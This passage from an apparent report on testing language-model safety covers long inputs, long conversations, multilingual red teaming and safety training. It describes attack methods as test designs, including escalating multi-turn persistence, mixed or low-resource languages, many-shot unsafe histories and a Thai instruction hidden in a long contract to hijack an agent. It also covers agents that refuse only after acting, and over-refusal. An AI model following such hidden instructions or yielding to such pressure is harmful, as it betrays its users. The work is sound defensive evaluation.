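| Test | What the tester changes | What it can reveal | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request with harmless padding | Amount of unrelated text, and the position of the request in it | The effect of length and position | How the model treats a document it is supposed to use |
| Questions about a long document | The document and how much of it the model sees | The effect of relevant material | Whether length or content caused a failure, unless there is a short version too |
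| Long conversations | Number of turns and the user's behaviour | Drift and the effect of persistence | Whether the turns or the tokens mattered |
| Long agent tasks | The history of instructions, tool calls and results | Harmful actions, including those taken before a refusal | Whether a harmless outcome was due to good judgement or incompetence |

Padding tests need the fewest resources and are the easiest to interpret. They also tend to give reassuring results when the harmful request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), 15 models handled an average of 95% of explicit harmful requests safely when the requests were placed in 64,000 tokens of text, down from 100% without the text, but Gemini 3 Flash managed only 55%. An average close to the short-input score can therefore hide a model with a serious problem. A good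 padding result is also weak evidence of how a model will do on the other three tests, where the added text is related to the request.

To separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of length, a tester can give the model the same conversation both as a real exchange and as a transcript inside a single message, each followed by the same final request. The two inputs have almost the same length and content. If the model complies only in the real exchange, its apparent tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies is a more likely cause than length.

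### Changing one thing at a time

A sound test keeps the wording of the request fixed and varies length, position and relevance separately. The invented violation rates below show why.

| Text around the request | 500 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the request | 3% | 5% |
| On the same subject | 12% | 14% |

Relevant text adds 9 percentage points at either length, and the extra length adds 2. A developer who compared only the short unrelated input with the long relevant one would see a rise of 11 points and might attribute it all to length. Training the model on longer inputs would probably do little to reduce that rise. The developer should first add training examples in which the model responds safely to harmful requests about short documents.

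Real effects may not simply add together. If the long relevant input had a violation rate of 30%, length and relevance would be increasing each other's effects, and testing each separately would not have revealed this. The combination is therefore worth testing even when each change appears harmless alone.

As in a multilingual test, every harmful request needs a harmless counterpart, placed in the same padding at the same position and input length. The harmless set should include both borderline requests and requests that test competence, such as finding a fact in the document or doing a routine task that the model completes easily with a short input. If the model can no longer do the routine task at 200,000 tokens, a low violation rate at that length is weak evidence that its safety training still works.

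The padding also needs checking, because text on the same subject as a harmful task may give the model useful hints or contain alarming passages that trigger a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues tried to choose background articles that did neither. Random tokens avoid this problem and are easy to reproduce, but they don't look like anything a user would paste in, so unrelated fiction or reference articles are a better default.

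Finally, the tester should check that the judge doesn't also get worse as inputs get longer. When the padding is irrelevant, the judge can grade the request and answer without it, as in Hadeliya's tests. When the answer refers to a document, the judge needs some of the context, because an answer that repeats an attack method to explain how to defend against it may be harmless. A developer should compare the judge's grades with human grades at each length, as it does in each language.

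### Questions about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 cases, with contexts averaging 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens. Crowd workers chose a keyword such as "bribery" or "self-harm", collected web documents about it and wrote three instructions that might draw out an unsafe answer. The researchers kept the most provocative of the three. The cases cover seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task, including question answering, summarising and role play.

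Each model received every instruction in two prompts, once before the document and once after it. An instruction counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Three copies of GPT-4o mini graded the answers. One analysed the risk in the instruction, another summarised the document and the third gave the verdict. Their verdicts matched human labels on 92% of 500 samples, compared with 86% for a single copy.

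All 16 models were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone, and only the two Claude models scored above 55% with the document. The table gives some of the results as percentages of safe cases. The last column is a calculation of what the long score would be if the document affected neither answer and each answer's safety were independent of the other's.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both answers safe | Instruction-only score squared |
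|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

The scoring rule makes the long test stricter, because a model has two chances to fail instead of one. For Mixtral, that alone could in principle explain the whole drop. But the rule probably explains less than the last column suggests, since an instruction that gets a safe answer in one position will often get one in the other. The rule can't plausibly explain the drops of about 61 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 for Qwen2.5 7B. Reporting the two positions separately would have made the comparison with short inputs fairer.

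A good score on the short instructions didn't guarantee a good one on the long inputs. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranked second of the eight open models without documents and seventh with them. Safety also varied by task. With documents, the share of safe answers averaged 46.3% for question answering, but was under 30% when models were asked to generate text, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite. A developer that tests long documents only with questions will probably underestimate how often its model gives unsafe answers.

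The main comparison changes length and content together, so Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. In the first, they gave the models 400 instructions with no context, with random words, with an unrelated document and with the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents gave similar results. The document's relevance affected the GPT models more than the Llama models.

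For the second experiment, the researchers took 200 long documents, ranked the paragraphs by relevance and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. Llama's safety fell steadily as the documents got longer. The GPT models became much less safe when the first 500 words were added and changed little after that. For those models, a short relevant passage seems to cause most of the drop in safety, so a developer could find much of the problem without paying for long inputs. The Llama results are better evidence that length has an effect, since each longer version added paragraphs less relevant than those already there.

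These models are old, and 7,000 tokens is a small part of a current context window. LongSafety also contains only instructions meant to provoke unsafe answers, so it can't show whether a high-scoring model also refuses harmless tasks on the same documents.

### Agents with long histories

Hadeliya and colleagues used much longer inputs and included harmless tasks. They added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks that take several steps and use simulated tools, such as web search or a social media account. The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and consisted of random tokens, unrelated fiction, relevant articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest version of the benchmark's 44 tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would mostly come from the padding.

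The results below are for random tokens placed after the task description.

| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and reached zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
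| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by about 10 percentage points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the maximum length |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, then not tested | Stayed very high |

The two figures for Grok differ because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, Grok's refusal rate is about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the main text describes a fall by half. The abstract also reports that models with windows of one to two million tokens had lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens. That fits Grok better than GPT-4.1-nano, whose performance on harmless tasks was fairly stable up to that length. Both models still deteriorated long before their windows were full.

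Random tokens may exaggerate the problem. GPT-4.1-nano scored higher on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or relevant articles than when it was random tokens, and it scored lowest when the padding described other tasks. Real agents collect earlier instructions, logs and search results, which may be closer to padding that describes other tasks. The researchers also accessed the models through outside companies' online services, so filters they couldn't see may have caused some refusals.

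The models often refused immediately, but sometimes they refused only after using their tools, when they might already have gathered private information or sent a message. These late refusals made up a larger share of refusals in longer contexts, especially for Grok. A simple refusal rate counts early and late refusals equally, so a developer should score each action and record what the agent did before it refused.

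Even a careful set of agent tests can miss problems that appear only in long use. In an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

### When more refusals do not mean more safety

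GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose eightfold, which looks like an improvement in safety. However, the model also became worse at harmless tasks, so both changes could have reduced the harm it did. A rough calculation separates them. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Together, these changes would multiply its score on harmful tasks by

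$$0.5 \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

Hadeliya and colleagues found that the score on harmful tasks fell to about a third, close to this estimate. By this calculation, lost competence reduced the harm more than the extra refusals did. The calculation is approximate, because a model could earn partial credit for steps it completed before refusing, and some of the failures on harmless tasks may have been refusals.

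The extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than a response to harm. A confused model may fall back on a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", which a judge will count as a refusal. Length doesn't always have this effect, as models refused only 69 of Chroma's 194,480 harmless requests. When refusals do increase, the tester should compare harmful and harmless tasks. If a model refuses 60% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones with short inputs, then 75% and 50% with long ones, it refuses more often but is much worse at telling the two apart.

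Refusals caused by confusion may also disappear at another length or in the next version of the model. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, and it performed about equally on harmful and harmless tasks. At that length, its poor performance was the main limit on the harm it could do.

Grok shows the opposite risk. It refused fewer harmful tasks in long contexts, but by 200,000 tokens it couldn't complete even harmless ones, so its failure to refuse did little damage. A later version that handled long tasks well but still refused so rarely would do much more harm. A developer that improves a model's long-context ability should therefore repeat its safety tests at lengths where the old model seemed safe because it couldn't complete the tasks.

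### Long conversations

Drift can begin after very little text. In the Japanese medical conversations of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Three turns fill very little of a modern context window, so the conversation itself probably matters more here than dilution or a general loss of reliability.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models in much longer conversations. A second copy of each model played a user who kept seeking either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about making weapons. A safety classifier graded every reply. Depending on the model and the subject, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

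These figures don't show that the models' safeguards weakened steadily. Suppose the chance of a first violation is always 3% per reply, and a conversation never recovers afterwards. The share of safe replies would still fall to 83% by the sixth reply and 21% by the fifty-first, because the user has had more chances. To measure weakening, a tester should calculate the risk of a first violation at each reply:

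$$h_k = \frac{\text{conversations with their first violation at reply } k}{\text{conversations with no violation before reply } k}$$

If $h_k$ rises as the conversation goes on, the model is getting easier to persuade. In the real data, most of the drop in safety came early. Llama 3.2 went from 100% safe on the medical prompt to 43% by the sixth reply, then to 22% by the fifty-first. This suggests a quick response to pressure more than a gradual effect of length, although the published averages don't show when each conversation first failed.

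Salmani and Lewis also found that the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the model's replies continued to get worse. They suggest that earlier concessions made later ones more likely. They warn that a message the classifier marks as safe may continue a harmful request indirectly. The experiment used two prompts and one automated grader, with no comparison to an equally long harmless conversation. A useful control would be 50 harmless exchanges followed by the same harmful request, made once.

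The subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely three open models' activations matched their usual assistant character. All three drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored philosophical questions about AI. This measures internal change rather than harmful answers, but it suggests that a test set of long coding sessions would miss some of the most important drift.

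### What OpenAI measures

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This was an unusually direct admission from a developer, but OpenAI gave no failure rates.

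In October 2025, OpenAI added tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its safety evaluations. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The following May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training to recognise risks that become clear only gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

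OpenAI's newer tests use simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so each conversation develops differently, and OpenAI grades every reply instead of just the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in self-harm conversations followed OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the next month, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test. OpenAI also tested conversations in which no single message reveals the user's harmful intent.

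Grading every reply catches violations that a final-answer test would miss, but a rate per reply doesn't show how many conversations contain a violation. With 20 replies per conversation and a 90.1% chance that each is safe, only 12% of conversations would be free of violations if the violations were independent. If they all fell in the same tenth of conversations, about 90% would be free of them. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the simulated conversations or break down the scores by turn, so its figures can't show whether safety gets worse as a conversation continues. A developer should publish the rates per reply and per conversation, along with the risk of a first violation at each reply.

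Testers can also use real conversations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply and estimated how often it would break the rules in ordinary use. This reproduces real subjects and lengths better than a simulated user can. But an earlier model wrote all the previous replies, so the method doesn't test how the new model would respond to its own mistakes. Very long conversations will also be rare in the sample unless the tester adds more of them.

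### A test plan for a million-token window

Few safety results have been published for inputs near a million tokens. Hadeliya's run at 800,000 tokens used one small model and random text, and Fu and colleagues tested only up to 64,000 tokens. A developer that sells a million-token window will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

Chroma's study is a useful model for the test's layout, with eight lengths and 11 positions for each combination of question and text. A safety test can use fewer positions at first. The plan below starts with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, and places each one at the start, middle and end of both unrelated text and harmless text on the same subject. Inputs are at most 950,000 tokens long, to leave room for the developer's instructions and the answer.

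| Input length in tokens | Requests | Positions | Kinds of text | Inputs | Millions of tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 1,200 | 9.6 |
| 32,000 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 1,200 | 38.4 |
| 128,000 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 1,200 | 153.6 |
| 512,000 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 320 | 163.8 |
| 950,000 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 320 | 304.0 |
| Total | | | | 4,440 | 669.5 |

Running all 200 requests in three positions at every length would take almost two billion tokens, about 90% of them at the two longest lengths. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, the full version would cost about $3,900 and the reduced one about $1,300. Checking the grades would probably cost more than either. If the document comes before the request, the developer can often save the computation for the document and reuse it with many requests. The developer should still use several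 documents, in case one has an unusual effect.

The smaller sample of 40 harmful requests at the longest lengths leaves more uncertainty. Even if none of them gets a harmful answer, the true violation rate could be as high as about 7%. Repeating the same requests in other positions and texts does little to narrow that range. If failures appear at 128,000 tokens or rise sharply beyond that, the developer should run the full set at the longer lengths and add a length in between.

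This plan covers one language. Each additional language would take about 192 million tokens if the developer ran only the 500-, 32,000- and 128,000-token rows. The documents should be in that language, and the developer should match their length in tokens, not words.

Conversations and agent tasks need a separate budget. At 400 tokens per exchange, a conversation of 51 exchanges ends at about 20,000 tokens. The model processes the history again before every reply, so unless it reuses earlier computation, it processes about 530,000 tokens over the conversation. Two hundred such conversations would take about 106 million tokens, less than the total for the 128,000-token row alone. Models gave in to persistent users early in conversations, so a developer on a tight budget should probably run these tests before the ones at 950,000 tokens.

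## Red teaming the new capability

A benchmark finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to write prompts for. Red teamers choose each prompt after reading the last response, so they can follow up on odd answers and find problems nobody anticipated. However, the number of failures they find is a poor measure of how often the model fails. If testers find 30 failures in Thai and ten in Hindi, the model may be less safe in Thai, or the Thai testers may have had more time or skill. Developers therefore need red teaming to discover weaknesses and a fixed set of prompts to measure how common they are.

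### The procedure

1. Write the risk questions. "Is the model safe in Thai?" gives a tester nowhere to start. "Will it help someone defraud Thai pensioners?" describes a user, a victim and a failure.
2. Recruit people who know the language and the local harms, along with people who know how models fail.
3. Test each capability alone, such as short Thai conversations and long English documents.
4. Test the capabilities together.
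5. Reproduce each finding and grade its severity.
6. Turn the findings into test items and training data.
7. Keep some findings out of training, for testing the repaired model.

Reproducing a finding can take many attempts, because a model's answers vary. If a failure occurs in 5% of attempts, ten repeats will miss it about 60% of the time, and the tester needs about 60 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The tester should also make the same request in a short English prompt. If the model fails there too, the new capability isn't the cause.

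Grading can change the result of a red-teaming exercise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how a contractor, Trajectory Labs, tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, one was work that Anthropic's policy permits, and the other ten consisted of individually permissible help. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and four produced one only with the help of a second model. Anthropic grades such findings by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily someone could discover them. A weakness in Hausa shouldn't get a low grade for discoverability just because few of the developer's staff speak the language, since translation software makes it easy to try prompts in Hausa.

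Each finding should become several test items, including harmless ones to catch over-refusal. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 cases to test a content filter. They were asked to include both harmful text that the filter should block and borderline text that it should let through, and they could use slang and mix languages.

If the team has 60 findings of 12 kinds, for example, the developer could hold back three whole kinds from training, along with a quarter of the findings from the other nine. Testing on the quarter shows whether training fixed the weaknesses it targeted, and testing on the three whole kinds shows whether the improvement extends to weaknesses it didn't target. Translations of the same finding should either all be used in training or all be held back, or the test will contain items that the model has effectively already seen.

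### What Meta's red team found

Meta's red team for Llama 3.1 included experts in security, regional markets, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and integrity (the industry's word for fighting abuse on a platform). The team first tested individual capabilities in high-risk subjects, then tested capabilities together. Meta used both people and AI to search for failures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes four findings that matter here:

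- Conversations with several turns generally led to more harmful answers. A user could start with a fairly harmless request and ask for slightly more each time. Once the model had given a harmful answer, it could be difficult for it to recover, and Meta expected to see more of this as context windows grew.
- Mixing languages in one prompt or conversation could easily produce more violations than using a single language.
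- Low-resource languages could also produce violations. Meta's possible explanations were a lack of safety data, safety training that generalised poorly and the low priority of these languages in testing.
- Some answers involving slang or local references looked harmful until a reviewer realised that the model had misunderstood the reference.

The last finding is a reason to have native speakers check apparent failures as well as look for new ones. A reviewer who didn't know the slang might have recorded a violation, and the developer would then have trained the model to refuse something harmless. Meta gives no failure rates for any of the four, so developers can use them as a list of things to try but not as a ranking.

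### Whether poor answers still limit misuse

Meta added that attacks in low-resource languages often produced poor answers, "limiting real adversarial use". This was reasonable in 2024, but it is much less reassuring now. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) used an automated attacker to lead agents through harmful tasks over several turns. A higher score means the agent completed more of the harmful work. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% in English, 73.4% in Hindi and 71.1% in Telugu, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0%, 48.7% and 46.6%. If these models had been much less competent in Telugu, they should have scored lower there.

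The limit probably still applies to small models in languages they barely know, such as the models that repeated themselves in Twi in Oppong and colleagues' tests. Even then, the limit can fail to hold if the model answers in English, as one model did for most Telugu prompts in the joint testing exercise.

Before a developer lowers the severity of a finding because the model's answer was poor, it should check how well the model performs in that language. The developer can give the model a harmless task of similar difficulty in the same language, such as a routine chemistry calculation, and have an expert judge the result. It should repeat the check whenever the model's ability in that language improves.

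### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and in their own languages. They wrote as ordinary users, not attackers, because IMDA wanted to know what stereotypes appear in everyday use. Annotators confirmed 1,335 examples of stereotypes from the in-person event and 1,887 from the online one.

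Before the in-person event, the experts chose the biases that most concerned them in each country. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts said that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young, because people treat the old with more respect. A translated Western test that covers only prejudice against old people would miss bias against the young.

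Native speakers also noticed things in the answers that a translation would not reveal:

- In an English story about three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The text contains no insult, and a reader who doesn't recognise the names would see nothing wrong.
- A model accepted a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women. Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced.
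- A Hindi list of visionary leaders contained only Hindu-sounding names.

The exercise is much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Annotators accepted 67.2% of the answers that in-person testers flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those flagged in English. IMDA calls these percentages success rates and concludes that the models did significantly worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi. But the rates measure how often annotators agreed with testers, and they leave out every answer that testers didn't flag. The annotators also differed, since IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers and each country's own annotator graded the rest. IMDA cautions that the results are only indicative.

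The scoring rules affected the results too. Testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt but only one point for succeeding with three, and IMDA urged them not to use more than three. This helps explain why 86.1% of the confirmed examples took a single prompt, which IMDA presents as a sign that bias is easy to elicit. IMDA had a good reason to favor single prompts, since they are easier to turn into a benchmark. But a developer who wants to find failures in long conversations should give more points for failures that take more prompts.

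Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators ran short of time and struggled to label borderline answers as "harmful" or "not harmful". Some prompts made the model choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that the model may sometimes have picked whichever came first. Repeating those prompts with the groups in reverse order would have been an easy way to check.

### Using a model as the red teamer

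Few developers could assemble more than 350 people for every new version of a model. In automated red teaming, one model writes the prompts, reads the answers and adjusts its approach, and a judge grades the results.

In Anthropic's 2026 multi-turn tests, policy experts first write a specification of a simulated user's character, aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user, writing each message in response to the model under test. The grade covers the whole conversation, so one inappropriate reply fails it. Each subject has its own grading rules, so a score for self-harm can't be compared with a score for election interference. Afterwards, the experts read transcripts to find out how the tested model failed.

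Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much these tests can add. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to over 99% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 69% of the conversations (±9 percentage points). The single-message test alone would have revealed almost no problem. The two tests use different grading rules, however, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

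Experts who read Fable 5.1's conversations noticed that the model sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in on something it had already refused. These problems need different training examples, but the score can't distinguish them because both lower it.

Automation allows many more conversations, but counting them can overstate how much has been tested. Anthropic's new suite on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so its 160 conversations cover only 16 situations. If a model passes all ten conversations in one scenario, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 26%.

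Automated testers are well suited to searching combinations of language and conversation length. MM-ART, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) credits to Singhania and colleagues, holds conversations in several languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites its results: models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one, and up to 195% more vulnerable in long non-English conversations. If 10% of first English turns failed, these increases would mean failure rates of about 17% after five English turns and up to 30% in the worst language. *Helpful to a Fault* found no consistent increase in vulnerability outside English in newer models working as agents, so a developer has to test combinations of language and conversation length on its own model.

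Automated attackers lack local knowledge. A model playing a Thai user can write fluent Thai but still pursue the aims of an American user. *Helpful to a Fault* compared attack plans written in English with plans written in French, Hindi or Telugu, and the scores changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, a model wrote both sets of plans, so the comparison doesn't measure what a Telugu-speaking expert would have added. The study also found that the more tokens an attack message took compared with its English version, the less similar the two were in meaning (a correlation of −0.94). The automatic similarity measure may be less reliable in some languages, but someone should still read a sample of the attacker's messages before comparing languages.

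Testers can add local knowledge by starting from local material. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) generates disinformation tests from real fact-checks, because false claims differ between cultures as well as languages and a model's translation may carry Western ideas about other places. Local experts can also write the specifications. This seems to be rare, since none of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

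### Instructions hidden in long documents

Some failures may appear only when languages, length and tools are combined. For example, an agent might be summarising a long English contract containing an instruction in Thai to send the contract elsewhere. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a third party uses text to try to take control of the model. Such attacks can already succeed in one kind of English-language test with short inputs, so the result of the combined test is hard to interpret without simpler versions for comparison.

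| Document | Language of the hidden instruction | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Short, English | English | The starting rate |
| Short, English | Thai | The effect of the instruction's language |
| Long, English | English | The effect of length |
| Long, English | Thai | Whether language and length make each other worse |
| Long, Thai | Thai | Whether the instruction is harder to spot among text in its own language |

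The testers should use simulated tools and have the hidden instruction ask for something harmless but easy to detect, so that a failure does no damage. They should also check that the agent can read Thai and finish the user's task, since an agent that can't may look safe only because it is unable to follow the hidden instruction. A native speaker should check whether the agent told the user about the instruction, which is better than silently ignoring it.

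In Singapore's second red teaming challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. Anthropic's automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model for each cybersecurity task. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1, compared with roughly 100 hours on Opus 5. Publishing the effort lets readers judge how much weight to give a report that found nothing. A developer should set a budget for each language, because otherwise testers will probably spend most of their time on English.

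A budget doesn't show whether testers are still discovering new problems. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, gives a rough answer:

$$P(\text{next finding is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds found exactly once}}{\text{total findings}}$$

If six of the 12 kinds in the earlier example turned up only once among the 60 findings, the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 10%. The estimate assumes the search continues in the same way. Testers who all come from Bangkok may stop finding new problems even though someone from southern Thailand would find several in a day. A sensible rule is to spend the minimum budget, continue until new kinds become rare, and then bring in one new tester. If that person quickly finds a new kind of problem, the team isn't finished.

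### Protecting the testers

Red teamers may spend their days reading about suicide, abuse and violence. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that commit to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. A developer should also limit the hours people spend on the worst material, let them decline particular subjects without losing pay, and offer counselling in a language they speak well.

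These protections are hardest to provide in the languages that most need testing. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* notes that human red teamers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. If a team has only one Yoruba speaker, that person may have to read every harmful answer in the language, with no colleague to take over or give a second opinion. The developer should recruit at least two people for each language and use automated grading so they have less to read.

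Some testers also face legal risks. Insulting the monarchy is a crime in Thailand, for example, so a tester there could get into trouble for writing a prompt that would be unremarkable elsewhere. The developer should get local legal advice before testing begins and keep testers' names out of the shared records.

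## Training safety into new languages and longer inputs

Once developers know where a model fails, they can retrain it. Almost any large set of refusal examples will lower the violation rate, but it is harder to do this without also making the model refuse harmless requests, especially in languages and at input lengths for which few examples exist.

### Meta's safety data

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, workers at data vendors wrote most of Llama 3.1's safety examples. These contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the safety policy made fine distinctions, so Meta built AI tools to help people check the examples. Meta found that the quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity.

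Meta collected both harmful prompts and borderline ones, which the model should answer helpfully. The borderline examples teach the model where to stop refusing. Meta also used language models to generate additional harmful prompts, partly by altering existing prompts to reflect new kinds of attack. One method, Rainbow Teaming, varies the prompts along several dimensions to keep them diverse.

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta mixed the safety examples with its general helpfulness examples, and used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in the harder risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, and it was worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones.

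Size isn't a reliable guide across model families, though. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B was the safest model after preference training but also the most likely to refuse harmless prompts. Qwen2.5 72B, about the same size, kept a stable refusal rate even with the largest training sets. A developer should therefore work out the mix for each model rather than copy a published ratio.

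Meta then used both kinds of prompt in preference training. For one pair of answers to a prompt $x$, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{better}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worse}}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is usually a refusal and the worse one is harmful help. For a borderline prompt, the helpful answer is better than the refusal.

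Meta found that pairs of answers worked especially well when the two answers were nearly at right angles in an embedding space. Such a space represents each text as a list of numbers, and similar texts point in similar directions, so two differently worded refusals would make a poor pair.

### Adding data for each language

Meta found that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages, so it collected safety data in each one. Some languages benefited from examples in other languages, while others needed more examples of their own. Meta added harmful and borderline examples in small steps, tracking how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. It doesn't say how many examples each language needed, which would be useful for other developers to know.

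In Meta's tests, the 405-billion-parameter model with the Llama Guard 3 filter was at least as safe as two competing systems in every supported language. Without the filter, it had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. Meta didn't name the competitors, and outsiders can't reproduce these internal figures.

### Unsafe examples in a long input

For long inputs, Meta focused on a weakness that Anil and colleagues had described. Many examples of unsafe behaviour in a prompt weaken refusals, and a longer window has room for more of them. Meta fine-tuned Llama on inputs that contained such examples but ended with a safe answer. It reports that this greatly reduced the violation rate and effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals.

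If each example were 200 tokens long, 256 examples would take up about 51,000 tokens, less than half of Llama 3.1's window. A million-token window could hold about 5,000 examples. A developer with a window that long would need to repeat the test with many more examples before relying on Meta's result.

Meta measured long-input safety with two benchmarks:

- DocQA gives the model a long document containing information that somebody could misuse, then asks questions about it.
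- Many-shot gives the model an invented chat history full of unsafe answers, then an unrelated final prompt.

Many-shot has no borderline prompts, so a model that refused everything after an unsafe history would get a perfect score. Meta's finding about false refusals must therefore come from other tests. In Meta's figures for the two benchmarks, which are also internal, Llama had lower rates of both unsafe responses and false refusals than one competitor. It was significantly safer than the other competitor but refused more harmless requests.

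The training examples dealt with imitation of earlier answers, only one of the ways a long input can weaken refusals. They may do little when a model complies because a document makes a harmful request look like ordinary office work.

### When capability training erodes safety

Meta lengthened Llama's context window during pre-training, before it taught the model to refuse. Many developers instead start with a finished assistant, perhaps one they downloaded, and fine-tune it for a new language or longer inputs. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if all the new data is harmless.

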